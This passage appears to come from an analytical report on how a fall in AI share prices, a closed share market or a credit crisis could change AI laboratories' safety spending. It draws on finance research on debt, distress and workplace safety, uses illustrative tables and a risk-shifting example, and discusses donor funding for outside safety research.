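*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), uses injury records from individual American workplaces. Injuries became more common when a company had more debt or lost cash flow, and less common when it gained cash. Some of the cash flow changes had outside causes unrelated to how dangerous the work was, so a shortage of money seems to cause injuries and not merely be a sign of bad management. Companies with more injuries were also worth considerably less, which suggests that neglecting safety was a poor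 way to save money, even for shareholders.

Debt appears to affect products as well as workplaces. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of bankruptcy, were more likely to have to recall their products.

But bankruptcy itself may relieve some of the pressure. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, measured airlines' quality by mishandled baggage and punctuality. When airlines were in financial distress, their quality declined and they cut fares to raise cash quickly. After they filed for bankruptcy, which in the United States protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises, quality was better than it had been in distress. The most dangerous time may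 therefore be while managers are still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

Even a company that is not in trouble can feel pressure to meet profit forecasts. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, compared companies that just met analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that just meet a forecast have often strained to do so. About one in 24 workers at these companies was injured or fell ill in a year, compared with one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%. The companies that just met forecasts had given staff heavier workloads and cut spending that managers could postpone. The difference in injury and illness rates was larger where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injuries.

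### How much of this applies to an AI laboratory?

| Study | Closest situation in AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | A laboratory with large losses, such as OpenAI | Partly, because a laboratory can save money by postponing a risky model, whereas an airline has to keep flying |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | A small laboratory that loses its funding | Fairly well for staff and testing budgets |
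| Kini and colleagues | A laboratory or data-centre company with heavy debts | Only partly, because cloud and data-centre companies owe much of the debt and do not decide how to test models |
| Phillips and Sertsios | A laboratory that might run out of cash | Well for reliability, less well for dangers that customers cannot see |
| Caskey and Ozel | A listed laboratory about to report its results | Well, because delaying a model can make a company miss a forecast |

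The effects at a laboratory could be larger than in these studies. An injured worker or a recalled product costs the company money within months, and managers know it. Research on controlling future models may prevent an accident several years away, and nobody would notice for a long time if it stopped. Caskey and Ozel's result about insurance also suggests a larger effect, since companies let safety decline more when they bore less of the cost.

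On the other hand, many people at the laboratories believe that their technology could be catastrophic, and they are probably more likely to resign over cuts to safety work than staff at an ordinary manufacturer. Five studies of ordinary accidents cannot show which difference matters more. They make it likely that financial pressure reduces safety effort at laboratories too, but they give little indication of how much.

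### What would a laboratory cut first?

Customers care about some kinds of safety, such as protection against data leaks, so a laboratory short of money has good reason to keep the people who do that work. Research on whether much more capable models will deceive their developers has no paying customers, so it is easier to postpone.

Technology companies' job cuts in 2022 and 2023 are a partial precedent. The Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value in 2022. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team that September. In November, Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company with about $13 billion of borrowed money. Microsoft, which was cutting 10,000 jobs, eliminated its ethics and society team early in 2023, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI and was spending more on AI. These cases show that such teams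 have no special protection in a slump. They do not prove that companies cut safety staff first, because the cases are selected and many other employees lost their jobs too.

Cutting safety work would save a laboratory very little. With its latest annualised revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI would have to cut its third-quarter costs by around 40% to break even. If safety work makes up 3% of those costs, which is only a guess, ending it would provide less than a tenth of the saving needed. Most of the cuts would have to come from computing power for training and serving customers. A determined board could therefore protect safety work at low cost, but safety work will shrink too if managers cut every department by the same proportion.

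A slump could make some safety research cheaper. If customer demand fell, some of the computing power that Anthropic has to pay for anyway would be idle, and the company could give it to safety researchers while losing almost no sales. Researchers working on more capable models would want it too, so the company would still have to choose between them.

### Slower training and fewer rivals

A laboratory with less money for training takes longer to reach a dangerous level of capability, and safety researchers can use the extra time. Suppose, as a simplification, that each kind of research progresses in proportion to the money spent on it. The amount of safety work finished before models reach a given capability is then

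safety work finished = yearly safety work × years until that capability

| Cut in capability research | Cut in safety research | Time until the capability | Safety work finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 25% longer | 25% more |
| 20% | 20% | 25% longer | The same |
| 20% | 40% | 25% longer | 25% less |
| 50% | 50% | Twice as long | The same |
| 50% | 75% | Twice as long | Half as much |

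A fall in share prices could shrink safety budgets without leaving people less prepared. If a laboratory cuts safety and capability research by the same percentage, it still finishes as much safety work before reaching a given level of capability, and governments and outside researchers have longer to catch up. In this calculation, the fall makes things worse only if safety research shrinks by a larger percentage than capability research.

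The calculation assumes that every laboratory slows down. If only OpenAI does, the date depends on Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company, and OpenAI cuts its safety work without delaying that date. Research would also slow less than spending at first, because existing data centres would remain. If chips last five years and the industry stopped buying them, about four-fifths of its present capacity would be left after a year. Bankrupt owners might also rent or sell that capacity cheaply to laboratories that still had money. After the dot-com crash, surviving internet companies similarly benefited from the fibre-optic cables that failed telecoms companies had laid.

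A long slump might also remove some competitors, which makes a disaster less likely in most theoretical models of an AI race. The real benefit would probably be smaller than in these models, because a failed laboratory's researchers would take their knowledge to its rivals and someone would buy its AI systems. A new owner might also drop the laboratory's governance protections.

### Why debt encourages gambling

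Shareholders in an indebted company keep what is left after it has paid its lenders. If the company fails, they lose their shares but do not have to cover the rest of the debt, so a bad gamble can be attractive to them.

A hypothetical AI lab owes $80 billion and must choose whether to test a model carefully or rush its release. If it tests carefully, it will be worth $90 billion. If it rushes, it has a 50% chance of being worth $140 billion and a 50% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $20 billion.

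| | Value of the company | Shareholders receive | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful release | $90 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion |
| Rushed release that succeeds | $140 billion | $60 billion | $80 billion |
| Rushed release that fails | $20 billion | Nothing | $20 billion |
| Rushed release, on average | $80 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |

Rushing reduces the company's average value by $10 billion but triples its shareholders' expected payoff, because the lenders bear most of the loss. Without debt, shareholders would prefer the careful release, but in this example they prefer rushing once the company owes more than $40 billion. A fall in the company's value has the same effect as extra debt, since it leaves shareholders with less to lose.

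Debt also discourages safety spending. Suppose the laboratory could spend $1 billion on a test that prevents some accidents. If the laboratory would be bankrupt after such an accident, the shareholders pay for the test but most of the benefit goes to the lenders.

Lenders know this, so they write conditions into their loans and may refuse to lend to a company that takes wild risks. Managers also want to keep their jobs. Erik Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied oil and gas companies, which can drill in new areas or in safer ones where they have already found oil. As their debts grew relative to their value, they did less of the riskier drilling, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But drilling a dry well mostly hurts the company and its lenders. An AI accident could hurt millions of people who have no contract with the laboratory, and lenders have less reason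 to write conditions that protect those people.

Anthropic is far from the point at which its shareholders would gain from gambling. Its commitments to buy computing power are partly like debt. If the price of computing power fell by 30%, Anthropic would be paying about $240 billion more than the market rate for $800 billion of capacity. That is roughly all its cash but less than a sixth of its value at the offer price, so its shareholders would still have a great deal to lose. The theory is more worrying for a company with large losses, little cash and payments due soon.

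### Gifts that depend on AI shares

Safety researchers outside the laboratories often rely on donors whose wealth is in technology shares. Two events in 2022 show what can go wrong.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In 2022, after its available assets had fallen by about 40%, it cut a planned donation to global health charities by 30%, from $500 million to $350 million. One would expect a donor planning for decades to cut its giving by less than its assets fell.

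The second case was much worse. The Future Fund, financed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed more than $100 million in grants during 2022, some of it for AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The case shows how abruptly money from a single source can stop, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary donors react to a fall in share prices, because fraud destroyed FTX.

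AI shares could soon matter far more to charities than Facebook shares did. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's planned public benefit fund would start with about $75 billion of shares at the offer price. If the fund spent 5% of its assets each year and gave a tenth of that to safety research, the research would receive $375 million a year, or about $190 million if the share price halved. Donors probably gave between $100 million and $200 million to AI safety in 2024, so AI safety work could be better funded after a crash than it was before the boom.

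The main danger is that prices could fall before employees who intend to donate their shares have sold them. Not all of them can sell yet, and charities may be hiring in expectation of their gifts. A charity that keeps two years of expenses in cash could survive a correction, but one that expands before the gifts arrive might have to close. Outside funding would also fall just as laboratories were cutting their own safety work. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are valuable because their budgets do not depend on Anthropic's share price.

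A slump would help outside researchers in one way, by making each donated dollar go further. Laboratories currently pay salaries that no charity can match, and scarce chips make large experiments expensive. In a slump, laboratories would have fewer jobs to offer and chips would be easier to get.

### Who would gain ground?

A correction would strengthen developers that do not need investors, most clearly Alphabet. Pejic argues that money leads almost directly to better models, and that Google is in an unusually strong position because it owns its chips, cloud and models, as well as the products through which people use those models. Alphabet's shares would probably fall with the others, but it could keep funding research from its advertising profits. Even in the recession year of 2009, Google's revenue grew by about 9%.

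For safety, this shift has mixed effects, since Alphabet can afford a delay most easily but has the least formal obligation to accept one.

State-backed developers could also gain, particularly in China, where the government can direct banks and public funds to support companies it considers important. A shrinking American lead would make rules such as a mandatory wait harder to pass. Laboratories short of money might also turn to Gulf states' investment funds, which could want influence in return.

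Customers trying to save money might switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's warning that such models may be cheaper to use but that their safeguards are easier to disable or remove. A slump could therefore reduce the danger from the most capable models while increasing misuse of slightly weaker ones.

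### Three kinds of correction

The net effect depends on how a laboratory can still get money. In the table, "down" means lower than it would have been without the correction. Safety budgets have been growing, so they could be "down" in this sense and still increase.

| | Moderate fall | Closed market for new shares | Credit crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Prices fall by a third and stay there, but companies can still sell shares | Investors buy almost no new AI shares for two years | Lenders also refuse to refinance AI debts, and some data-centre companies fail |
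| Safety investment | Slightly down | Down at OpenAI and new laboratories, roughly steady at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Down at most laboratories |
| Confidence in that direction | Low, but fairly high that the change is small | Moderate | Fairly high |
| Overall danger from AI | Little change | Probably lower | Could go either way |

If Anthropic's share price fell moderately and settled a third below the offer price, the company would be worth $1 trillion and still have about $250 billion in cash. It would have no financial reason to cut safety work, and Google DeepMind would have even less reason to. The main effect would be on staff, who would be poorer and might push for a new product to revive the share price.

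OpenAI would have to accept a worse price for its shares, but it could still get the money. At its third-quarter rate of loss, it needs about $44 billion a year. The table shows how much of the company new investors would own after providing that amount:

| OpenAI's valuation before the new money | Share of the company sold to raise $44 billion |
|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion (the price it is seeking) | 3% |
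| $852 billion (the March valuation) | 5% |
| $426 billion (half the March valuation) | 9% |
| $200 billion | 18% |

A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than in an earlier round. OpenAI could miss its $1.25 trillion target by a wide margin without a down round, since any valuation above $852 billion would be an increase. A down round would be embarrassing and might make suppliers and employees doubt the company. But at half the March valuation, the existing owners would give up only a few more percentage points of the company each year. OpenAI would probably slow its purchases of computing power before it had to lay off many people.

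If laboratories that depend on selling shares spent 10–30% less on computing, as estimated earlier for a fall of this size, capability research would slow somewhat. Safety research could slow by about the same percentage, in which case the same amount of safety work would be finished before AI reached a given capability.

Investors sometimes refuse to buy new shares at almost any price. By Jay Ritter's count, about 380 companies went public in the United States in 2000, but only about 80 did in 2001, and fewer in each of the next two years. Young technology companies cut their research when they could no longer raise money by selling shares.

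If AI share prices fell, the gap between the laboratories would widen quickly. Pejic writes that a single bear market could once have caused Anthropic and OpenAI to fall behind, and Anthropic's listing has largely removed that danger for it. OpenAI could last perhaps two years on the money it raised in March, or less if it kept buying equipment. Its choices would be to shrink, borrow, or find a rich partner such as Microsoft.

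OpenAI would then resemble the distressed airlines, which cut fares and let quality fall. It would probably favour products that bring in revenue within months and spend less on research on future models, including safety research. It might also cut testing before a release, because each week of delay would use up cash. The OpenAI Foundation would still have the formal power to halt a release, but it would find it harder to insist on a delay that might bankrupt the company.

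New laboratories, including those founded to work on safety, would suffer most because they have no revenue and depend entirely on investors. Across the industry, though, spending on capability would probably fall by at least the same percentage as spending on safety, and there would be fewer serious competitors. The overall danger would therefore probably be lower, although this conclusion relies on models of racing that nobody has tested on real laboratories.

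The AI industry has borrowed so much that a fall in share prices could turn into a credit crisis. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank estimates, according to Morningstar, that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

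Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that do not appear as debts in a company's accounts. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data centre and rely on rent from a technology company to repay the loan, part of which the technology company may also guarantee. Lenders then find it hard to tell how much each company owes, and many lenders may depend on the same few tenants. The Bank warns that these arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

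The Bank found that hedge funds made the autumn's price movements larger by reducing their borrowing, but that the disruption did not spread much to other markets. In a more severe shock, it expects that investors who had lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds. That would raise interest rates for everyone and make it much harder for the AI industry to borrow, when it expects to borrow even more in 2027.

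Anthropic could survive a severe credit crisis. If its revenue halved to $34 billion a year and its computing bills averaged $80 billion a year, its cash would cover the difference for about five years, not counting wages and other costs. But some of its suppliers might fail. A cloud company that could not refinance its loans might not deliver the capacity Anthropic had ordered, which would slow both research and sales. OpenAI would find it hard to borrow at a time when it also could not sell shares.

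All five studies suggest that safety effort would decline under this much pressure. Companies would be short of cash, heavily indebted and desperate to meet their targets, and the incentive to gamble would be strongest at those closest to failure. Gifts to outside researchers would shrink as well. It is therefore fairly clear that safety investment would fall, but unclear by how much.

The effect on overall danger is much less certain. Hardly anyone could afford to build larger data centres, so training would slow more than in the other two cases. But one desperate laboratory could do a lot of harm by releasing a capable model untested, and state-backed developers abroad might keep going.

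Governments might also have to decide whether to rescue an AI lab. When the American government rescued banks in 2008, it limited their executives' pay. It could require a lab to accept outside testing or a minimum safety budget in return for a loan. But a government that feared losing its lead to China might instead require the lab to move faster.
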